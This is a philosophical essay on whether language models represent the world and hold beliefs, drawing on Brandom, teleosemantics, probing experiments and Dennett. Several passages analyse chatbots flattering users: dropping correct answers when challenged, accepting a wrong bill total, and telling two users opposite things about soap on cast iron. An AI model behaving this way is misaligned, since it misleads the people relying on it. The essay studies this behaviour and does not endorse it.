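Arai and Tsugawa think that Brandom's theory suits language models well. Models learn rules of inference, such as that apples are fruit, from the way people use the words, without anyone programming them in. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", BERT's attention links "it" strongly to "pig", and Brandom explains reference partly by such links between expressions. Arai and Tsugawa also compare people's negative ratings during training to the sanctions that uphold norms in a community. They see it as an advantage that the theory leaves open whether models have mental states.

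The first two points show at most that models draw inferences and keep track of pronouns, which the causal version of the theory also allows for. The comparison with sanctions does concern norms, but Arai and Tsugawa conclude from it that what counts as correct for a chatbot depends on people's preferences. If raters liked chatbots that agreed with users, it would be correct for a chatbot to accept a user's wrong total on a bill. Brandom needs to distinguish what people treat as correct from what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa do discuss other difficulties. Brandom's own version of the theory takes perception into account, which a text-only model lacks. He also deals in whole claims, whereas networks process continuous vectors.

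Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* that language models conform to patterns without following rules. Adults treat what a child says as a commitment she has to answer for, whereas training adjusts a model to statistics about words. He grants that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but he calls this a simulation of assertion because nobody is taking on a commitment.

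The contrast with children isn't as sharp as Sambrotta needs. In Sellars's account, children also learn their first patterns by reinforcement, and this counts as an introduction to a practice partly because of the adults' attitude. If adults began to treat a model's outputs as commitments, Sambrotta would have to say what a child can do in response that the model can't. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes a middle position by distinguishing responding to norms from owning them. A chatbot that says Paris is the capital of France adjusts when someone corrects it, so on this view it takes part in the practice, but it doesn't treat the claim as a commitment for which others can hold it accountable.

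Muhammad tried to test this in November 2025 by asking a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban, partly because such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told it that long-term studies showed the companions worsened mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claim and make a ban easier to defend, but it never said that the earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how it would revise its view than at revising it. However, the test was one conversation with one model, and a careful person might give an equally conditional answer if someone mentioned studies without naming them.

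Tortoreto (2026) argues in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models* that language models have derived but not original intentionality. Their derived intentionality is "dynamic" because, unlike words on a page, they produce new sentences that suit the context. In Tortoreto's view, models lack original intentionality because it requires ownership of normative status, meaning that a subject can be held answerable for its commitments, and not because they aren't conscious or biological. Training on human ratings doesn't provide this ownership, since it only adjusts models to other people's norms.

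This changes what "original" means, since the usual sense requires only that a state's aboutness not be borrowed from anyone. A dog that hears its owner's car may expect its owner to come in, without being answerable for any commitment. If Tortoreto's condition applied to all states, the dog's expectation would have no intentionality of its own, which is hard to believe. The condition is more plausible for assertions, and a model that couldn't assert anything might still have states about something.

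### What makes it right to hold a speaker responsible?

Tortoreto calls the gap architectural and says a differently built system could close it. That suggests that standing depends on what a system can do. If standing depended only on how others treated the system, a new law might be enough to close the gap.

Being held responsible is not enough for meaning. Medieval courts sometimes tried and executed pigs for killing children, but the pigs had never been able to follow the law. A speaker also does not always need other people's recognition. American courts once refused to let enslaved people testify against white people. The courts were wrong not to listen, because enslaved people could make claims and justify them. This suggests that a speaker's abilities make it right to hold the speaker responsible, even if speakers must learn those abilities in a community.

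Retracting a claim is one such ability, but chatbots sometimes withdraw correct answers merely because a user objects. A more informative test, which a chatbot could pass, would give it good objections to false claims and bad objections to true ones. If it had advised someone to eat a red berry now and was then told that the berry was a blackberry, it should also withdraw that advice, because red blackberries are unripe.

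It is less clear how a chatbot could keep its commitments over time, because we would have to decide whose commitments they were. The same network can hold thousands of conversations at once and give users opposite answers to the same question. If the network is the speaker, it often contradicts itself. If each conversation is a separate speaker, that speaker may no longer exist when someone later challenges the claim. An agent that kept a record of its claims and consulted it in later conversations would be a better candidate for having lasting commitments. People also forget what they have said, but they are still bound by their promises because it is clear who made them.

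In his earlier paper, Sambrotta argued that a responsible speaker must be able to learn from sanctions, and that we can't hold machines responsible because they can't appreciate punishment or reward. Training changes a model's later behaviour, but adjusting a thermostat changes its behaviour too. But scorekeeping also has a milder sanction, where people stop taking the speaker's word. A speaker could respond by checking its claims more carefully, without suffering. A person who felt no pain or shame could still tell us that it was raining, so requiring the ability to suffer seems too strict.

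People usually hold someone other than the chatbot responsible for what it prints. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. Sambrotta doubts that chatbots make assertions on someone else's behalf, because usually nobody identifiable takes responsibility for what they print. In this case, the tribunal held the airline responsible. But employers also have to pay for their employees' mistakes, so we can't infer from the ruling whether the chatbot had any commitments of its own.

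## When does a learned internal state represent the world?

A dog can expect its owner to come through the door without being answerable to anyone for that expectation. If the expectation is still about the owner, something other than belonging to a community of speakers must make it so. Naturalistic theories of content try to explain what a state is about by its causes, uses and history. These theories suit questions about machines because researchers can measure every number inside a network, and its developers know how they trained it.

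The theories differ, but most of them impose some version of three conditions on a state that represents something:

- The state carries information about it. Smoke carries information about fire, because a fire is more likely when there is smoke.
- The system uses that information. The rings in a trunk carry information about the tree's age, but the tree does nothing with it, so the rings don't represent its age for the tree.
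- The state can be wrong. If an alarm goes off when there is no fire, that has to count as a mistake about fire, not as a correct response to burnt toast.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding adopts these conditions as building blocks that defenders of different theories can use in their own ways. She does not claim that the conditions define representation.

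### The frog and the bee

A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. Usually the thing is a fly and the frog gets a meal, but sometimes it is a bee. We would like to say that the state in the frog's visual system that triggers the snap is about flies, and that the frog has mistaken the bee for one.

If a state is about whatever causes it, however, the frog can never be mistaken. Flies and bees both cause this state, so it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog is right when it snaps at a bee. If a pellet also triggers the snap, we have to add pellets to the list, and the frog is still right. Chisholm's example of Karl, who says yes to "Hund?" when he sees a fox, raised the same difficulty.

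On Dretske's stricter notion of information, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state and some background conditions. If both flies and bees trigger a state, it doesn't carry the information that there is a fly. Information in this sense can't be false, so it can't by itself explain mistakes.

To fix this problem, Dretske separated what a state indicates now from what it is supposed to indicate. He first said that a state represents whatever it carried information about while the creature was learning, so it is in error if something else triggers it afterwards. Later he said that a state has the function of indicating something if it came to control behaviour because it indicated that thing.

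Millikan explained what a state represents by looking at whatever uses it. A frog's tongue and stomach have helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state that triggers the snap means roughly that there is food there. When a pellet triggers the state, the state is false. This account allows for error because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, just as a stopped heart is still supposed to pump blood.

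Theories of this kind are called teleosemantics, and they don't all agree about what the frog's state represents. In the frog's evolutionary past, flies, food and small dark moving things nearly always occurred together. Karen Neander thought that the state's content depends on what the frog's visual system can respond to, which is a small, dark, moving thing. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food. So selected functions make error possible, but they don't settle which responses are errors. Dennett would say that there may be no exact answer, as he said of the fish's symmetry detector. The same problem arises for language models, whose internal states might represent facts about the world or facts about words.

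### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and destroys his body as he stands nearby. By coincidence, the tree's molecules form an exact copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets his friends and goes to his house, where it seems to write articles. It has never learned anything and has no ancestors, so nothing has selected its states for any function. If content depends on selection, the copy has no thoughts.

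Many philosophers regard this as a refutation of teleosemantics. The copy has the same brain as Davidson had and does the same things, and it is hard to believe that it isn't thinking about the front door as it opens it. (Davidson himself denied that it had any thoughts, because it had never learned the use of a word from anything.)

Millikan accepts the result. In her view, teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts actually are, so it doesn't have to fit our reactions to an event that never happens. A perfect duplicate of a banknote is not money if no bank issued it, even if shops accept it. The reply is consistent, but the comparison with money is not wholly convincing. We cite people's thoughts to explain what they do, and whatever made Davidson turn the key is also present in the copy. Others soften the result by pointing out that the copy would start to learn at once, so its states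 would soon acquire functions.

The story has a counterpart for networks. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained language model. (Copying the model's file is different, because the copy inherits the results of training much as offspring inherit the results of evolution.) The accidental network would give the same answers as the trained one, and any experiment on its activations would have the same result. Yet on a theory like Millikan's, only the trained model's states could have content. So if such a theory is right, experiments on a finished model can't show by themselves that its states represent anything. We would also need to know how the model came to have those states.

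### One grammatical feature, three experiments

Harding turns the three conditions into experiments. For each input, the earlier layers of a network produce a vector of activations at some layer, and the later layers use this vector to compute the output. If a sentence begins "The man with the children", the next word should be "is", not "are". We might suppose that the vector represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

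To find out whether the vectors carry this information, researchers record them for many sentences and train a probe to classify the subject as singular or plural from the vector alone. They then try the probe on sentences that they held back. The mathematics behind this is short:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the subject's number and h is the vector. H(Z) is how uncertain we are about the number before we see the vector, H(Z | h) is how uncertain we are afterwards, and the difference is the information that the vector carries about the number. A probe's average penalty for wrong or hesitant classifications can't be smaller than H(Z | h), so the vector must carry at least H(Z) minus that penalty. For example, if half the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, and if a probe's average penalty is 0.1 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.9 bits about number.

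But the probe is a separate program. Millière and Buckner point out that this kind of decoding is only correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The information may be like a tree's rings, which record the tree's age but which the tree doesn't use.

To test whether the model uses the information about grammatical number in the vector, researchers remove some of that information and check how the output changes. Suppose the model originally gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using the information, it should now give each about 50%. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the change has made its predictions worse by affecting tense, but the model still gets number right.

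The change might also produce 50% each by scrambling the model's information about the structure of the sentence, so that it could no longer separate the subject, "man", from the other noun, "children". Harding therefore requires that the change leave everything else as it was. Researchers can check this by training probes for other properties and making sure that their classifications hardly move. They can also compare the change with a random one of the same size. They can't check every property, so the evidence for use is always a matter of degree. Lasri and colleagues ran a test of this sort when they erased grammatical number from BERT's activations.

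The test for error starts from a sentence that the model gets wrong. Suppose that after "The man with the children" it prefers "are". The vector may have the value for a plural subject, or it may have the right value and the error may occur later. Researchers can change the vector until the probes classify the subject as singular, again leaving everything else alone. If the model then prefers "is", a wrong internal value caused the mistake; otherwise, they have to look for another cause. In Harding's own example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and one suggested explanation is that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the internal value from verb to noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

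If the vectors carried no information about number, instead of a wrong value for it, the model's bad guesses would show ignorance rather than misrepresentation.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but drops the third, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still reliably produce success on a particular task, so success doesn't always go with accuracy or failure with error. A hiker may get home with a map that is wrong about everything except one path. This is a fair point about what explains success, and it means that researchers needn't catch a state being wrong before they count it as a representation. But the theory still needs to allow for error, because the hiker's map is inaccurate only if it could be wrong about the other paths.

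A state that passed all three tests would represent whether a sentence's grammatical subject is singular or plural, which is a fact about the sentence. Harding chooses the task whose performance she wants to explain so that she can avoid the question of whether anything in a model is about the world outside the text. Someone who has an answer to that question can still use her tests, because a general argument that models represent the world wouldn't establish which features of it they represent.

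### The vector grounding problem

Harnad's question about how symbols get their meaning applies to vectors too. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a vector in a model trained only on text could be about anything except text. They found that people meant at least five things by "grounding":

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing in the world that it is about.
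- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations used in perceiving and moving.
- Relational grounding connects it with other representations, for example through inferences.
- Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they understand one another.
- Epistemic grounding connects it with a body of knowledge, such as a database.

They argue that only referential grounding would solve the problem. A database about dogs helps only if its entries are already about dogs, and two speakers can't agree on what they mean unless they already mean something. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) thinks the problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters here.

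In the final version of their paper (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In a summary published the same year, they argue that text can supply the information because the people who wrote it live in the world. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with quarks and ancient cities. They admit one large difference, since a text-only model depends entirely on indirect connections.

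Their main argument about selection concerns training after pretraining. Suppose someone asks a model whether Rome or New York is further north. One internal pattern might vary with the latitudes of cities, and another with how often people write about snow there. Rome is slightly further north, so feedback that favours correct answers will tend to strengthen the first pattern and weaken the second. If it does, the first pattern persists because it carries information about latitude, and on a theory like Dretske's or Millikan's, it therefore represents latitude.

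One objection is that raters reward answers they *believe* to be correct. If they all thought New York was further north, their feedback would strengthen the wrong pattern. More generally, training might select states that track what raters like to hear. This problem is serious when raters don't check the facts, and less serious when they do. When developers train a model on computer programs by running them, the feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. So the argument works for some kinds of feedback and some subjects, but it doesn't show that every state in a chatbot is about the world.

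Another objection is that the pattern for latitude probably formed in pretraining, and later training only kept it. But selection can give an old feature a new function. Feathers, for example, probably evolved for something other than flight, perhaps warmth, and selection later preserved them partly because they helped birds fly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that sensors and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They aren't necessary if text and feedback are enough, and they aren't sufficient because a model that takes in images may track only patterns of pixels, unless its training selected it to track something more. Attaching a language model to a robot, where it turns spoken orders into commands for a separate controller, doesn't by itself ground the model either. The controller moves the robot, and its success or failure has no effect on what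 the language model's states do.

That last argument doesn't apply to robots that learn from acting. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models. Developers train these systems on images, language, and records of the robot's posture and movements. At least some of their internal states survive training because they help the system choose actions that have the right effect. The case that such a state has content is about as good as it is for the frog, though having content doesn't amount to having a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that any of these models understands language or is conscious.

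### Facts about the world or facts about words?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubts that predicting text can give a model's states functions of this kind. He argues that what a system's parts represent depends on what the whole system is for. A chatbot built to diagnose illnesses has to track symptoms such as rashes, so its states could well represent them. GPT-3's function was to continue text, which required only information about words.

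GPT-3 could answer many trivia questions, such as who was king of England before John. Butlin gives two possible explanations. A state inside the model might represent that John succeeded Richard I, or that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He prefers the second explanation, partly because we can expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. He also argues that using GPT-3 to look up facts doesn't change what its states represent, because a thing's function in the relevant sense comes from what shaped it, and this use didn't shape GPT-3.

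In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about the vectors that certain older programs learn for words. He applies a theory like Millikan's in detail and finds that these vectors describe the contexts in which words appear.

The point about misconceptions is weak. People repeat misconceptions too, because they learn most of what they know from others, and someone who says that Napoleon was very short has a false belief about Napoleon, not a true one about sentences. Butlin's main argument is better, but it assumes that a state with a function concerning words can't also have one concerning the world. The frog's state helps it eat by helping it catch small dark things. Similarly, a model may predict sentences about kings by keeping track of who succeeded whom.

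Whether a learned internal state represents the world is partly an empirical question. If a model only stored which sentences are common, it should do badly where the right continuation depends on a situation that no earlier text described. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained probes to look for such situations in a model's activations. For example, after a passage in which someone takes a key out of a chest, a probe would try to tell whether the chest is empty. This is information about what the passage describes, not about its wording. But the chest is fictional, so the result couldn't show that anything in the model was about a real one.

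Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively claim that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their best case is a board game, where the position determines which moves can come next.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to keep track of every disc's colour to know which moves are legal.

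Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. After training on about 20 million games that a program had generated by picking legal moves at random, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when they removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and tested it on games that began with that move, so it couldn't have been relying on memorised games.

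They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the best probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board. Probes trained on the activations of an untrained network misclassified about a quarter of squares, so the best probes' accuracy depended on the network's training.

To test whether the model used the information the probe detected, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe assigned the opposite colour to one disc. If the model was using this information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the change, its predictions differed from those moves by an average of 2.68 errors per board, and with the change the average fell to 0.12. The method also worked for positions that could never arise in a real game.

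These experiments meet Harding's first two conditions for the colours of discs. To meet the third, someone would have to take one of the model's rare illegal predictions and show that correcting the value for a particular square corrects the prediction. Li and colleagues made the same kind of intervention, so there is no reason to think the test would be impossible.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the first probes had used the wrong labels. Simple probes classified discs as black or white poorly, but they classified more than 99% of squares correctly when the labels were "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent. These labels suit the task because the model predicts moves for both players and the same rule applies to each. A probe can show that a vector carries information about black and white even if the model uses a different distinction, so the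 probe's labels may not match what the model represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that much of what language models represent may be alien in this way, because the models have to succeed at different tasks from ours.

Later work suggested that the model was less systematic than it had seemed. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the model works out the colours of the discs and found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. This is often true but fails when the move captured discs in some other direction, so other rules have to outweigh it. The analysis didn't rule out that the model had also learned a compact general method, but the results could be explained without one.

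In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello models to reconstruct the whole board. The models often got the board wrong, but their wrong boards tended to allow the same next moves as the right ones. The researchers also trained a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, but when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation.

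The later results don't show that Othello-GPT represents nothing. A system's states can carry information and be used even if the system has no single elegant method for working out its answers, and the frog's visual system has no such method either. The results do count against the stronger claim that the model contains a single consistent copy of the game, which it could apply to any question about the game. Some theories require a matching structure like this, and Goldstein and Levinstein list it as a separate condition. The boards that allow the same next moves also bear on what the states are about. Training rewarded Othello-GPT only for predicting moves, so a follower of Millikan might say that its states represent the available moves, and represent the colours only as far as they affect those moves.

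### From Dallas to Austin

A small network that has only processed Othello moves has little to track besides the game. Large language models are harder to study, but researchers now do similar experiments on them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, but they found that a group of internal features (patterns of activation) that are active when a text concerns Texas helped produce the answer. When they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

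This is the experiment that would test Jones's guess about Lima and Peru. It shows that the model takes an intermediate step, that some of its internal states carry information about which US state is in question, and that the answer depends on that information. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that didn't pass through Texas, so even here the model combines a general method with something closer to a memorised link. They found the features using a simplified stand-in for the model, then checked them by changing the activations of the model itself. They say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts they tried.

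Goldstein and Levinstein review work of this kind and conclude that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, and that the open questions are how they do it and which parts of the world they represent. They treat whether the models believe anything as a further question.

Someone who shares Butlin's doubt can still say that the features for Texas are about the word "Texas" and the contexts in which it appears. Exchanging them for the features for California would then change which words the model predicts, which is all that anyone observed. A feature that responded only to one English word would fit this description well. But in 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature in another of their models, Claude 3 Sonnet, that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. These inputs share no single word or set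 of contexts, but they all involve the bridge, so it is more natural to say that the feature carries information about the bridge.

The feature's function is still unsettled. Training might have preserved the feature because it helped the model describe the bridge correctly, or only because it helped predict the next word, in which case its response to photographs is a by-product. The answer depends on how the feature developed during training. Examining the feature alone can't reveal that history, because a network that got the same weights by accident would have an identical feature.

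## Does a system have beliefs if beliefs explain its behaviour best?

Interpretationists, most famously Dennett and Davidson, think a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough, whatever the system is like inside. On this view, deciding whether a system has beliefs is much easier than deciding whether a feature inside a network is about a bridge, which may require knowing how training produced the feature.

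### Dennett's strategy

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. You could try to calculate the move from the state of every circuit, but it is much easier to assume that the computer knows where the pieces are and wants to win. Dennett introduced this idea, which he called the intentional stance, in *Intentional Systems* (1971). It has four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
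2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to notice.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs or its purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

Dennett says that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it really is a believer. This seems to count too many things as believers. A lectern never moves, so we could "predict" its behaviour by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we learn nothing about lecterns this way that we didn't already know.

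*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* asks why we should explain an animal's movements by its thoughts when a chemical explanation goes deeper and could be more precise. If the answer is only that we may look at things however we like, then thermostats have beliefs too. Dennett has a better answer in his story about Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the path of every particle. We hear a woman tell her husband on the phone that he can bring his boss to dinner if he picks up some wine. We predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A Martian predicts the same thing after an enormous calculation, and can't understand how we did it so easily. If the husband takes a different road, the Martian has to start again, but our prediction still holds. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says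 that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". A Martian that never notices these patterns misses something true about people.

For Dennett, beliefs are real because the patterns are. In *Real Patterns*, he compares beliefs with centres of gravity. You can't find a chair's centre of gravity by sawing the chair open, but it helps explain when the chair will tip over. He contrasts this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but probably useless. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, on which a system clearly has a pattern only if a short program could do the interpreting. With enough ingenuity, we could read beliefs about France into the vibrations of a rock, but we would have to make up the translation case by case.

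### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson reached a similar view by asking how we could understand people whose language nobody had ever translated. When Kurt says "Es regnet", an interpreter could work out what he believes if she knew what he meant, and vice versa. At first she knows neither, and can only observe which sentences he accepts and when. Davidson proposed that she assume Kurt is consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. If he accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, she can conclude that the sentence means it is raining, and that he believes this when he says it. Once she has interpreted enough sentences, she can also recognise his mistakes. Davidson called this radical interpretation, and thought a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what Kurt means and believes.

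A chatbot's sentences look like English, so its users skip the work of interpreting them. Davidson argued in a 1990 essay on the Turing test that they shouldn't, because someone who sees only typed replies can't tell how the machine's words are connected with things, and so can't tell whether it means anything by them. A system that describes photographs or acts on objects gives an interpreter more evidence of that connection.

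Fodor and Dretske held that a belief that it is raining is an internal state that represents rain and has the right effects, such as making a person who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella. Without such a state, no amount of observed behaviour is enough for the belief. Interpretationists usually expect complicated machinery inside anything that behaves like a person, but they don't require a separate state for each belief.

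### The machine that looks up every reply

If behaviour were enough for thought, Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up all its replies in a giant table, could think. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who fill the table by listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeping those in which one side always replies sensibly. They might decide what counts as sensible by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. At each turn, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next sentence of that conversation.

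Blockhead talks as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant until we learn how he does it. Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence. He would still count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

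The obvious reply is that nobody could build Blockhead. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and Block supposes, admitting that the figure is arbitrary, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

The table would need far more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were simply the capacity to give sensible replies, even an imaginary machine with that capacity would be intelligent. This seems right, and it is a problem for Dennett if he says that predictable behaviour is all there is to belief. But behaviour can still be very good evidence of belief in the actual world, where the table is too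 large to build.

One could also require that a system work without a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that adding this requirement concedes his main point, because it concerns what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault. Block had considered one such fault, that the machine couldn't discuss this week's news, and replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

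McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the programmers have to do the thinking. Suppose a program modelled a human mind, and most people agreed that it thought. Another program could automatically convert it into a table with the same replies. Programmers often speed up software by storing results in advance, and McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, we should grant them to the faster version too. One might object that the thinking happened while the computer filled in the table, and the table only records it, as a recording preserves a song without anyone singing. But people also store answers, and someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 still knows it. It is hard to say how many answers a system could store before it stopped thinking.

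Language models don't raise this difficulty in its extreme form, because they are far too small to be Blockheads. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two trillion bytes. A list of Block's 10¹⁵ possible opening remarks, at about 100 characters each, would take up 50,000 times as much space, even without any replies. Lin (2026) writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that pretraining does not produce "a table of canned completions". A model has to compute most of its replies, although it may have memorised some common ones. This removes Block's reason for denying that the model has beliefs, but doesn't show that it has any.

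### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that language models do have beliefs, and they don't start from a theory of what belief is. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can reliably tell when someone has answered a question. By the same everyday standard, ChatGPT answers questions.
2. So we have good reason to think that it does.
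3. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of someone with beliefs and intentions, which in turn depend on many others.
4. So our reason for thinking that ChatGPT answers questions is also a reason for thinking that it has this whole network of mental states.

It is reasonable to start from observed behaviour rather than from a theory of belief. We decide that a stranger has told us the way to the station without first needing such a theory, and philosophers disagree about theories of belief much more than people disagree about who has answered a question.

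The third step is harder to accept. A railway timetable answers the question of when the next train leaves, and nobody thinks it has intentions. In this undemanding sense of "answer", the first step is true but the third is false. In a more demanding sense, answering does require belief, but the sceptic disputes that ChatGPT answers questions in that sense. Cappelen and Dever could reply that no timetable can explain its answer or correct itself when someone spots a mistake. This reply is fair, but it relies on ChatGPT's other abilities, not just on the fact that it answers questions.

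The last step has a weakness that Dretske pointed out in similar arguments. You see striped animals in a zoo and conclude that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they aren't mules painted with stripes. But painted mules would look the same, so looking at the animals gives you little reason to rule that out. Normally you can ignore the possibility because zoos don't paint mules. Similarly, we can normally ignore the possibility that a person's answers come from something with no beliefs. We can't ignore it with a language model, because pretraining trains the model to produce the text that people with beliefs would write.

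If mental states do come as a network, gaps in the network are evidence against the original observation that the system answers questions. Suppose a chatbot says that a bridge is closed and, in the same reply, sends the user across it. On Cappelen and Dever's own view, this is some reason to doubt that it was really answering. A holist has to count such failures as well as the successes, though one lapse proves little, since people also contradict themselves.

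### Representations without steady behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories and ask whether language models meet their conditions. They think that models have internal representations, but that belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They quote Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire together: to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. By this definition, a system could represent a great deal and still behave too erratically to believe anything.

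Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the model can adjust its strategy to other agents. The result might also reflect the model's training data, since researchers have written a lot about this game.

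They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to see its answers as different means to one goal. The same problem affects theories like Fodor's, because it is hard to call a representation a belief if it guides behaviour under one wording but not another.

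### Is soap bad for cast iron?

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her grandmother never washed a cast-iron pan with soap, and asks whether her grandmother was right. The chatbot says she was, because soap strips off the protective coating. In another conversation, a man complains about his flatmate's silly superstition that soap ruins cast iron. The chatbot agrees that it's silly and says modern washing-up liquid is too mild to damage the pan.

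Neither user gave the chatbot any evidence about soap, and interpreting it as a single believer that keeps changing its mind doesn't help us predict what it will tell the next person.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that an apparently unstable model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may not believe everything it says. This hypothesis predicts both replies. But we still can't tell what the chatbot believes about soap, since a flatterer would say the same things whether it believed soap was safe, believed it wasn't, or had no belief about it. As with the wrongly added bill, we could find out by leaving out the user's opinion. For example, we could ask for instructions for cleaning a restaurant's pans and vary the details. If the instructions always allowed soap, we could reasonably say that the chatbot believed soap was safe and had misled the woman.

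Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that each conversation may be a separate agent with its own beliefs. On this interpretation, the chatbot in the first conversation believes that soap is harmful and the one in the second doesn't. We could test this by later asking the first one how to remove burnt egg from the pan. If it recommends salt and hot water and warns, unprompted, against using a soapy sponge, its earlier reply was part of a pattern. If it recommends washing-up liquid, it probably never had a view about soap, even during that conversation.

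The chatbot may instead be playing a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) suggested thinking of chatbots in terms of role play. An actor playing a doctor can say that the patient will recover without believing it, because only the character believes it. But an actor also has beliefs of their own, including some about the part. Lin treats language models as simulators of discourse and says that competence at a task doesn't imply agency, so on that view there could be a character without an agent playing it. An interpretationist would find this hard to accept if the character is consistent. If the character's beliefs predicted everything the system did, including what it did to real files or pans, it isn't clear what would make those beliefs fictional.

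Finally, the chatbot may have no belief about soap at all. Given only the two replies, this seems the best interpretation, because the rule "agree with whatever the user seems to think" predicts both replies more simply than any belief about cast iron does. But to follow that rule, the chatbot has to work out that the woman trusts her grandmother and the man doesn't trust his flatmate. So the replies are better evidence of beliefs about its users than of beliefs about pans.

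An interpretationist decides which of these is the believer by looking for where the pattern of behaviour is. The hardware is unlikely to be the believer, because a company can process successive messages in one conversation on different machines. The network may be the believer if the same belief shows up in all its conversations. If not, the believer may be the individual conversation or the character in it.

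### Useful ways of talking

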